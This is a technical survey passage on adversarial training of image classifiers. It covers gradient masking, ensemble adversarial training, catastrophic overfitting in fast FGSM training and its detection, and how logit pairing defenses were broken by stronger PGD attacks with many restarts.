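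They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine fell from 0.13 on the undefended network to 0.02 on the defended one. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on the sign of the change for 56.5% of the values, and 0.02 would mean 51%. The first gradient on the defended network therefore gave almost no information about where a longer search would end.

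The average gradient was longer for the defended network (0.17) than for the undefended one (0.10), which rules out a flat loss surface as the cause of the failed attacks. Defenses such as defensive distillation, by contrast, shrink the gradient until the attack fails numerically. A loss plot with a labelled vertical axis can also show this difference, but only around one input, whereas the average gradient length covers the whole test set.

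The same experiments on MNIST show that the degenerate minimum depends partly on the architecture. FGSM training reduced the approximation ratio from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another. In a fully connected network, whose loss stayed close to linear, the ratio fell from 49% to 16%. In a fourth network, with a layer that randomly deletes part of the input during training, it fell from 25% to 8%. Without this layer, the ratio fell to 1%. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the random deletions make the attack's perturbations more varied. They did not try this on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that deleting inputs significantly reduces accuracy.

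A further test counted adversarial directions. For a chosen number $k$, Tramèr and colleagues constructed $k$ vectors of signs at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the signed gradient. If the loss were linear, a step of size $\varepsilon$ along one of them would on average achieve this fraction of the rise that FGSM achieves:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\,\delta_j\right] = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} |g_j|$$

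In this formula, $g$ is the gradient itself, not its sign, and $\delta$ is the step. With 100 directions, each produces a tenth of the rise. The researchers then counted how many directions led to a misclassified input, for 500 images that the network had classified correctly.

For the undefended Inception v3, they found more than 50 such directions around 30% of the images. For the defended network, at budgets of 10 levels or more, they found no adversarial directions around roughly 80% of the images and at least 90 around most of the others. Every direction in this test leans towards the gradient, so a misleading gradient would produce a count of zero, and the box may still contain misclassified inputs.

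### A random first step

The plots suggested the random first step of R+FGSM, the attack used in the three-input example, as a way out of the small area where the gradient misleads. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues combined this step with Step-LL and called the result R+Step-LL. With $x'$ again standing for the image after a random step of size $\alpha$, the attack is:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y_{LL}))$$

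The budget was 16/256, and the random step used half of it. For comparison, they also ran Step-LL with two gradient steps. The table gives the error rates on 10,000 test images:

| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, defended | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
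| Inception ResNet v2, defended | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step made the attack stronger on every network, including the undefended ones, so an improvement does not by itself indicate masking. The size of the improvement is better evidence, since the error rate rose by about 10 points on the undefended Inception v3 and by 38 points on the defended one. The shorter gradient step does not explain the improvement. According to the 2017 version, FGSM with the shorter step and no random start was weaker than ordinary FGSM on every model.

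More surprisingly, the attack with a random first step did better than the attack with two gradient steps, with an error rate of 64.8% compared with 58.3% on the defended Inception v3. If the two-step attack also uses half of the allowed change on each step, both attacks finish with a gradient step of the same size and differ only in the first step. One follows the gradient at the image, and the other moves each pixel value up or down at random. Under that assumption, the gradient at the image gave a worse first step than random choice.

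The training procedure may explain this. The network had trained on Step-LL examples of many sizes up to 16 levels, so the point the two-step attack reaches after its first step resembles a training image, and the loss surface may be misleading there too. By contrast, a random step leads to a point that the training attack would hardly ever have produced.

The defended Inception ResNet v2 is an exception to the claim. On this network, the two-step attack did better than the random-start attack, 41.6% to 37.5%, as it did on all the undefended networks. The network's approximation ratio of 8% indicates that its gradient was still misleading, but the gradient was better than a random direction.

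### Training on attacks from other networks

Training can reach the degenerate minimum because the network's weights determine how strong the training attack is. Tramèr and colleagues therefore introduced ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch uses attacks computed either on the network in training or on one of several other networks, chosen at random. The other networks are already trained and stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken their attacks.

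They trained one Inception v3 with two fixed networks, a second with three, and an Inception ResNet v2 with two. They tested these models on attacks transferred from networks not used in the training. The "worst transferred attack" below is the most harmful of 20.

| Network | Error, no attack | Error, Step-LL | Error, worst transferred attack | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
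| Single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 17% |
| Single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 8% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 14% |

Ensemble training made the gradient more informative. The approximation ratios returned most of the way to those of the undefended networks, and a two-step attack again did better than R+Step-LL. Transferred attacks also did less damage. Some masking may have remained, since for two of the three ensemble-trained networks the strongest transferred attack still did more damage than a direct Step-LL attack. However, this compares a single direct attack with the strongest of 20 transferred ones.

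The method did not make the networks robust to an attacker with access to their weights. Multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL produced error rates similar to those on the network Kurakin and colleagues had trained. Even the single-step attack became more effective, with an error rate of 43.3% on the Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks. The error rate rose partly because the attack now had a usable gradient, which made the measurement more accurate. A smoother loss surface around the image would therefore not have been evidence that these networks were robust.

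The resistance to transferred attacks also did not last. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defenses, where attackers could not see the models. In an April 2020 revision of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transferred attack had reduced its accuracy to 22%. By then other researchers had trained ImageNet classifiers on multi-step attacks, an approach that Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge supersedes their own.

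They also tried to close the gap by training on the randomized attack. After 100 passes through MNIST, a convolutional network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. Randomizing the first step apparently did not prevent the same kind of failure. In 2020, however, Wong, Rice and Kolter trained on a very similar attack and achieved robustness comparable to that of multi-step training by tuning the sizes of the random and gradient steps and stopping training early. Early stopping matters because a network that becomes robust during single-step training can abruptly lose that robustness if training continues.

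## Catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training: how the surface changes during a run

The ImageNet networks in the previous section had already reached the degenerate minimum when Tramèr and colleagues plotted their loss. Later studies recorded this change in smaller networks during training. A network that resists PGD can lose most of its resistance within a hundred weight updates, and its loss surface changes shape at the same time.

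### Why single-step training returned

PGD training is slow because every update of the weights requires a new multi-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the training time of one CIFAR-10 classifier at about 83 hours with the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues. A 2019 method called "free" adversarial training was cheaper. It takes one large gradient step per update, starting from the perturbation left over from the previous update, and the resulting classifiers resisted PGD. Wong and colleagues saw no reason why a perturbation made for one batch of images should suit the next, and suspected that any start away from the original image would help. They therefore began each FGSM step at a random point in the box:

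$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi\left(x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y))\right)$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The attack resembles R+FGSM, but the noise can take any value in the range and the gradient step is longer. Over ten runs on MNIST, these changes raised the trained networks' average robust accuracy from 34.6% to 86.2%. They also reduced the standard deviation from 36 points to less than one, so the outcome depended much less on chance.

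The results on CIFAR-10, for a budget of 8/255 and a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, depended just as much on the details:

| Starting point of the training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

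These runs took about 12 minutes each. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. Wong and colleagues also checked that the robustness was real by using an exact solver on small digit classifiers. At a budget of 0.1, they proved that 96.8% of the images were safe from every attack after single-step training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

In the failed runs, the network became moderately robust, and then its accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training set), while it still resisted FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. For the run whose attacks started from the original image, stopping just before the drop gave a robust accuracy of 38.86%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71%, compared with 85% for the full run.

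### The loss stops being linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked an 18-layer network during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Near epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss that PGD reached in many steps had never been more than 1.05 times the loss that FGSM reached in one step.

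Since FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same throughout the box, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby, and called the result gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right]$$

Gradient alignment is 1 for a loss that is linear in the box. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, it was 0.85 before training began and 0.95 just before the collapse, then fell to 0.05 within an epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. They also proved that a wide single-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5. Such a network starts out fairly linear, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

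The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each small patch. The network then adds a constant, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which compares a pixel with its neighbours. In a smooth part of an image, neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so the filter's output is close to zero and a little noise can change its sign.

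A sign change matters because a patch contributes to the input gradient only where ReLU passes its value on. Consider a network with a single filter that gives all patches the same weight. If $n_{\text{before}}$ patches are active at the original image, $n_{\text{after}}$ at the noisy one and $n_{\text{both}}$ at both, the cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{before}}\; n_{\text{after}}}}$$

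Suppose an ordinary filter has 500 active patches out of 1,000, and noise switches off 20 of them and switches on 20 others. The cosine is 480/500, or 0.96. Now suppose a Laplace filter has only 20 active patches, noise raises the number to 480, and 10 are active both times. The cosine is 10/√(20 × 480), or 0.10. The small network behaved similarly. Most of the Laplace filter's outputs were negative at the original image, and noise turned nearly half of them positive.

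This filter and the weights attached to it also grew much larger than the others, so it dominated the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks, so the mechanism there may be more spread out.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented the collapse for every budget they tried up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Computing the penalty made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. A random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

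### Loss plots before and after the collapse

A low alignment means that the surface bends, but it doesn't show where the loss is high. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021; first posted in October 2020) plots the loss around a training image of a dog at three moments of a run, along the FGSM direction and a random direction. Before the collapse, the classifier labeled both the image and its FGSM example correctly. After the network had trained on that example, a short stretch of misclassified inputs appeared between the two points, though the classifier still labeled both correctly. In the third plot, the stretch had grown into a wide region. The first two plots use the same FGSM direction, so they differ because the weights changed.

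Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion. A full-size step jumps over the misclassified region, but PGD's many small steps can end inside it. Consistent with the plots, the average size of the successful PGD perturbations shrank as the collapse began, and the squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. A flat surface therefore cannot be why FGSM failed.

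Other papers include similar plots. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows slices from successive batches around the collapse and reports that small perturbations became more harmful than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots the same misclassified interval for an FGSM-trained network. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), a deliberately long training step of 14/255 caused the collapse, after which the loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation budget.

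To measure how common the distortion was, Kim and colleagues took all images that the network classified correctly both before and after an FGSM step, and tested 100 points on the line between the two versions. They counted the images with at least one misclassified point. In a 200-epoch run with random starts, such images appeared in epoch 22, exactly when accuracy under PGD collapsed. From about epoch 45 the distortion vanished and robustness returned, but after about epoch 71 robustness was lost for good. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never had the distortion.

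Teymourian and colleagues, who introduced the training method SORA in 2026, describe the stages in more detail. Early in FGSM training, the loss around an image is close to linear, and FGSM and PGD accuracy are similar. A few updates before the collapse, the surface already curves between the image and the FGSM example, but the classifier is still correct everywhere between them. The loss there then rises until the classifier gets points between the two wrong, which leaves the image and the FGSM example in separate regions of correct classification. Accuracy under an attack would not reveal the middle stage, because the classifier is not yet making errors.

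They also compared collapsed networks with ordinary and robust ones on three data sets: CIFAR-10, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells). One unit on the axes of these plots equals one full FGSM perturbation. In all three collapsed networks, the loss has a bump near the original image and flattens farther out along the FGSM direction. Ordinary training also distorts the surface near the image, but with no consistent pattern across data sets. Roughness close to an image is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic overfitting. A better sign is a bump within the perturbation budget, followed by a low, flat stretch at the distance the training attack reaches.

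### Accuracy along the FGSM line

A sweep over FGSM step sizes is a one-dimensional slice that plots accuracy instead of loss. Each image moves along its own signed gradient, and the graph shows the share of images that the network still classifies correctly at each distance. In Teymourian and colleagues' sweep, accuracy drops sharply at 2/255 and recovers at 6/255 as the images cross the bump in the loss. Accuracy also drops at −6/255, which means that the loss rises even in the direction that should lower it. This could not happen if the loss were linear.

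They also tested networks against FGSM at several step sizes, and against PGD with a budget equal to each FGSM step. This table compares a collapsed FGSM-trained network with a PGD-trained one, both trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Step size or budget | FGSM-trained: FGSM | FGSM-trained: PGD | PGD-trained: FGSM | PGD-trained: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
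| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network loses accuracy steadily as the step grows. The FGSM-trained network is far more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255, so the larger step is the weaker attack. At a budget of 3/255, PGD finds an error for nearly every image, while an FGSM step of the same size leaves 38% of them correctly classified. The misclassified regions must therefore extend well beyond the FGSM line, which the slice alone would not show.

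Teymourian and colleagues call the pattern epsilon overfitting because the network seems to have learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes. Training with a larger budget moved the peak in accuracy to larger steps, which supports this idea. However, the peak matches the training step only loosely. The training step was 8/255, but of the five sizes in the table, accuracy was highest at 5/255 and much lower at 9/255.

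### Detecting the collapse early

Comparing the gradients at the two ends of the training step can reveal the bend before errors appear. Teymourian and colleagues call their version of this comparison PertAlign:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x' + \delta, y)\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the image after the random start, and $\delta$ is the single gradient step. PertAlign measures the bending along the attack, whereas gradient alignment uses a random neighbour and so measures it in an average direction. PertAlign also adds almost no computation, because training already computes the first gradient to produce the attack, and the second requires only one more layer of the backward pass used for the weight update.

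For a short step, PertAlign has a simple connection to curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient at $x'$, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\alpha v$ the step. At the end of the step, the gradient is approximately $g + \alpha Hv$. The part of $Hv$ that is parallel to $g$ changes only the gradient's length, and the perpendicular part, $(Hv)_\perp$, turns it. Because the cosine of a small angle $\phi$ is about $1 - \phi^2/2$,

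$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\alpha\,\|(Hv)_\perp\|}{\|g\|}\right)^2$$

After a collapse, PertAlign is close to zero. This is far outside the range where the approximation holds, but the value still indicates that the gradient has turned completely by the end of the step.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825, about an eighth of an epoch later. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same time as PertAlign but required additional gradient computations. Two other measures, one of which counted training examples whose loss fell after the attack, changed only after the accuracies had separated.

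SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the length of the next training step. It treats the loss along the FGSM line as a parabola, with slope $s_0$ at the start of a step of length $\alpha$ and $s_1$ at the end. The parabola then peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s_1/s_0}$$

If the loss falls as steeply at the end as it rose at the start, the peak is halfway along, and the next step should be half as long. In practice, SORA replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a small constant, averages the slopes over recent batches, caps the result and picks a random length up to $\alpha^*$ for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, its accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks was 35.5%, compared with 0.4% for FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, the formula almost always gave the longest allowed step, so the step length rarely adapted.

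### The collapse batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse at a finer scale by saving an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, these values changed:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
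| Cosine between training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on unaltered images probably rose because the training attack had become ineffective, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images. Someone who tracked only this accuracy and the results under FGSM would conclude that training was going well.

In three runs with measurements every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. This is a longer warning than the 50 batches for PertAlign, but computing the cosine requires running PGD during training, which single-step methods are meant to avoid. The training schedules also differed, so it is unclear from the two studies which measure reacts first.

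After the collapse, the network's robust accuracy was 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255, even though PGD-10 broke it. Pan attributes this to large gaps between the logits, which flatten the loss and stall short attacks. Such flatness would have to be local, given the steep gradients that Kim and colleagues measured. Wong and colleagues detected their collapses with a five-step attack, so a monitoring attack with slightly too few steps may show high robustness even after a collapse.

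The images lost their robustness at different times. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with a small logit margin tended to become vulnerable first, and the order was similar in a separately trained network. A loss plot around one image can therefore show only when that image lost its robustness, and a plot around an image with a large margin may look normal when many others are already vulnerable.

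### What causes it

Researchers have offered four explanations for catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues suggested that the training perturbations are not diverse enough. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may become robust only at the sizes it has seen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the perturbations are too large for a linear approximation of the loss to be accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed step size, which leaves the points between the image and the FGSM example unchecked, and Teymourian and colleagues take a similar view. According to Pan, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

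Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the benefit of a random start by its effect on size. Part of the random noise cancels the gradient step, and clipping removes more. The root mean square change to a pixel value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change is about 7/255. For a step of 16/255 it is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues' run with this step also collapsed. The table lists the size of the training perturbation and the outcome for several attacks, all with a nominal budget of 8/255. N-FGSM, a later method, uses twice as much random noise and does not clip the result to the budget. Its typical change is calculated from the sum of the variances of the noise and the step.

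| Training attack | Typical change | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.0% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| FGSM, step 7/255, stopped early | 7/255 | 45.4% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 7/255 | 46.1% | Wong and colleagues |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 8/255 | 0.0% | Wong and colleagues |
| PGD-10, every change rounded to ±8/255 | 8/255 | 50.6% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
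| N-FGSM | 12/255 | 48.7% | Teymourian and colleagues |

The result of training on the rounded PGD attack is strong evidence against the diversity explanation. The attack always changes each pixel value by the full budget, yet training on it worked as well as ordinary PGD training, which reached 50.5%. The result also counts against the simplest form of the fixed-size explanation, because the attack's perturbations are as fixed in size as FGSM's.

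Perturbation size explains the results of the four attacks that use one gradient step and stay within the budget. Teymourian and colleagues point out that it does not explain N-FGSM's, because that method's perturbations are about one and a half times as large as those of plain FGSM. They credit N-FGSM's success to the greater variety of sizes, but their experiments suggest that variety matters less than choosing the right size. On PathMNIST, removing SORA's random choice of step lengths lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the calculation of the best length cut it to 17.2%.

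A training method by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It tests a few points along the FGSM line for each image and trains on the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. With three test points, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 33.9%, compared with 0.1% for random-start training and 40.5% for seven-step PGD training. They then applied the method's average step size from each epoch to every image in an otherwise ordinary run, and that run collapsed. The average step size was the same in both runs, so the benefit came from matching the size to the image.

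Pan's explanation answers a different question, namely why training does not repair the damage. The evidence comes from a slice through the weights, from an average $\bar{w}$ of the network's recent weights to its current weights $w$:

$$w(a) = \bar{w} + a\,(w - \bar{w})$$

After the collapse, the averaged weights were still robust. Moving from them to the current weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. A plot of the training loss along the line between the two sets of weights would look almost flat, so a second curve, for accuracy under PGD, is needed to show the drop in robustness.

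Resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs of a stronger single-step method. Without resetting, that method collapsed in half of its runs. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. Resetting did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts as well. Kim and colleagues recorded a temporary recovery that lasted more than 20 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing pulls the weights back.

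Loss plots over the input cannot test Pan's claim, because each plot holds the weights fixed. They also give little help in deciding whether oversized perturbations or a fixed step size causes the overfitting, since both explanations predict a bump in the loss between the image and the FGSM example. Experiments distinguished the two by changing the training attack and comparing the outcomes. The plots did narrow the search by showing that the errors lie inside the perturbation budget, on the line between the image and the FGSM example. The training attack skips the points between these two ends, and the method of Kim and colleagues tests them.

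None of the explanations accounts for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet results. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs at 6/255. This is the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. The reversal may be due to chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, given how much computation ImageNet runs take.

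## Logit pairing: bumpy surfaces with and without real robustness

After catastrophic overfitting, a loss plot typically has one bump between the image and the FGSM example. Plots of classifiers trained with logit pairing, a group of defenses from 2018, often have many bumps, even along random directions. Some of these classifiers lost nearly all of their robust accuracy under stronger attacks, while others whose loss surfaces were also distorted lost very little.

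### Three penalties on the logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three training methods that each add a penalty on the logits to the usual loss. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes differences between the logits of an image $x_i$ and those of its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$. For a batch of $m$ images, the training loss is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

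Here $J$ is the classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ measures the distance between two lists of logits, based on squared differences. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an image and its altered version belong to the same class. The penalty also teaches it that the altered image resembles that particular original.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses no adversarial images. It pairs unaltered images at random, so the two usually belong to different classes:

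$$J_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} D\left(z(x_i),\, z(x_{i+m/2})\right)$$

The network must now give two images different labels while keeping their logits similar. Suppose there are two classes and the logits for a pair are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The squared differences add up to 32. Dividing every logit by four cuts the sum to 2 and changes neither label, so a network can lower the penalty without becoming more robust.

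Kannan and colleagues had included CLP only as a comparison for ALP, and its results surprised them. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalizing the size of the logits directly, which they named logit squeezing (LSQ). Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write its loss, with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, as

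$$J_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x_i)^2}$$

CLP and LSQ add almost nothing to the time that ordinary training takes, whereas adversarial training on ImageNet took Kannan and colleagues about six days on 53 graphics processors. Both methods also relied on adding random noise to the training images. These are the robust accuracies they reported, next to those of PGD training on batches of half altered and half unaltered images:

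| Data set | Budget | Method | Robust accuracy | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | ALP | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | LSQ | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12/255 | ALP | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12/255 | CLP | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | ALP | 27.9% | 3.9% |

The ImageNet result attracted the most attention. The attacks used to obtain it took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could change a pixel value by at most 20/255, although the allowed range was 32/255 wide.

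### More steps against an ImageNet classifier

Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ALP classifier that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They used targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, because the original claim was about such attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the classifier gave the correct class for 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

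Plotted along the signed gradient and a random direction, the ALP classifier's loss surface was sometimes "bumpier" than an undefended network's, with a lower loss close to the image. A plot of the loss after each step of an attack on one image showed that the attack succeeded on both networks but needed more steps on the ALP classifier. The bumps slowed the attack in this way for nearly all images, but at the full budget both networks had an accuracy of roughly zero.

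The ALP researchers acknowledged this result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The claimed 27.9% was for an Inception v3, while the released model was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 × 64-pixel images, according to the code page *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model is not robust and casts doubt on the original claim, but does not measure the model behind that claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, advises researchers to release the model they evaluated.

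According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the released model also differed from the method Kannan and colleagues mainly advocated, which combined ALP with adversarial training. Its classification loss was computed only on unaltered images. Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions, along with CLP and LSQ.

### Many local maxima around a digit

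No CLP or LSQ models were available, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They plotted the loss on planes spanned by two vectors of random signs. On MNIST they scaled each vector to 0.15, half of the perturbation budget of 0.3. If the axes run from −1 to 1 times these vectors, every point in the plot is within the budget. On CIFAR-10 they scaled each vector to the full budget of 16/255, so with the same axes about half of the plot is outside the budget.

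Around the MNIST digits, the CLP surface had many local maxima, points where the loss is higher than at all nearby points. A gradient attack that reaches one can't increase the loss with a small step in any direction, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere in the box.

Mosbach and colleagues responded by making the attack stronger. They ran PGD with many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated the best attack from up to 10,000 random starting points, counting an image as robust only if every run failed. The table gives the results for 1,000 MNIST digits. "Default PGD" takes 40 steps of 0.01, and "tuned PGD" takes 200 steps of about 0.2. The percentage before "adversarial" is the share of adversarial images in each training batch. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values.

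| Training | Default PGD | SPSA | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP only | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| 50% adversarial | 95.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| 50% adversarial, with ALP | 97.2% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| 100% adversarial | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| 100% adversarial, with ALP | 96.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

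For CLP and LSQ, tuning the attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 30 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 25 and 34 points, respectively. Robust accuracy also fell on CIFAR-10, from 27.0% under default PGD to 1.7% under the strongest attack for LSQ, and from 2.8% to zero for CLP.

### Why longer steps and restarts work

The box around an MNIST digit is 0.6 wide in each pixel value. Default PGD can move a value by at most 0.4 in total, so it cannot cross the box, and its short steps follow every bump. With a step size of 0.2, PGD can cross the box in three steps and pass over a narrow bump.

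Even a well-tuned run can end at a low maximum, and where it ends depends on where it starts. If a run from a random point finds an error with probability $p$, then the probability that at least one of $n$ runs finds one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For an image with $p = 0.001$, ten starts find an error about 1% of the time, while 10,000 starts almost always do. Adding steps to a stuck run does not raise $p$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged, but an attack stuck at a low maximum also passes this check. The paper also recommends random starting points and reports that at least ten have been effective, but ten would be too few for this image.

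Histograms in the study by Mosbach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters. Each one plots the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs against the CLP classifier on a single digit. A vertical line marks a loss of 2.3, above which the classifier must be wrong. For some digits, only a few runs end with a loss high enough to fool the classifier, so someone who ran PGD only once would very probably count these digits as robust.

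Many local maxima alone do not cause this problem. The maxima that Mądry and colleagues found with their 100,000 restarts were about as far apart as random points in the box, but they all had similar heights, so it hardly mattered which one an attack reached. Around many of the CLP classifier's digits, the heights vary widely. A plot with several peaks of very different heights is therefore more worrying than one with many peaks of similar height.

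The 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each require two million gradients for an image that the model never misclassifies, 50,000 times as many as default PGD.

### Attacks without gradients

SPSA, the attack that Uesato and colleagues had used against other defenses, never asks the network for a gradient. It draws $n$ vectors $v_j$ of random signs, measures the loss a small distance $c$ in both directions along each, and averages the slopes:

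$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(\theta, x + c\,v_j, y) - L(\theta, x - c\,v_j, y)}{2c}\; v_j$$

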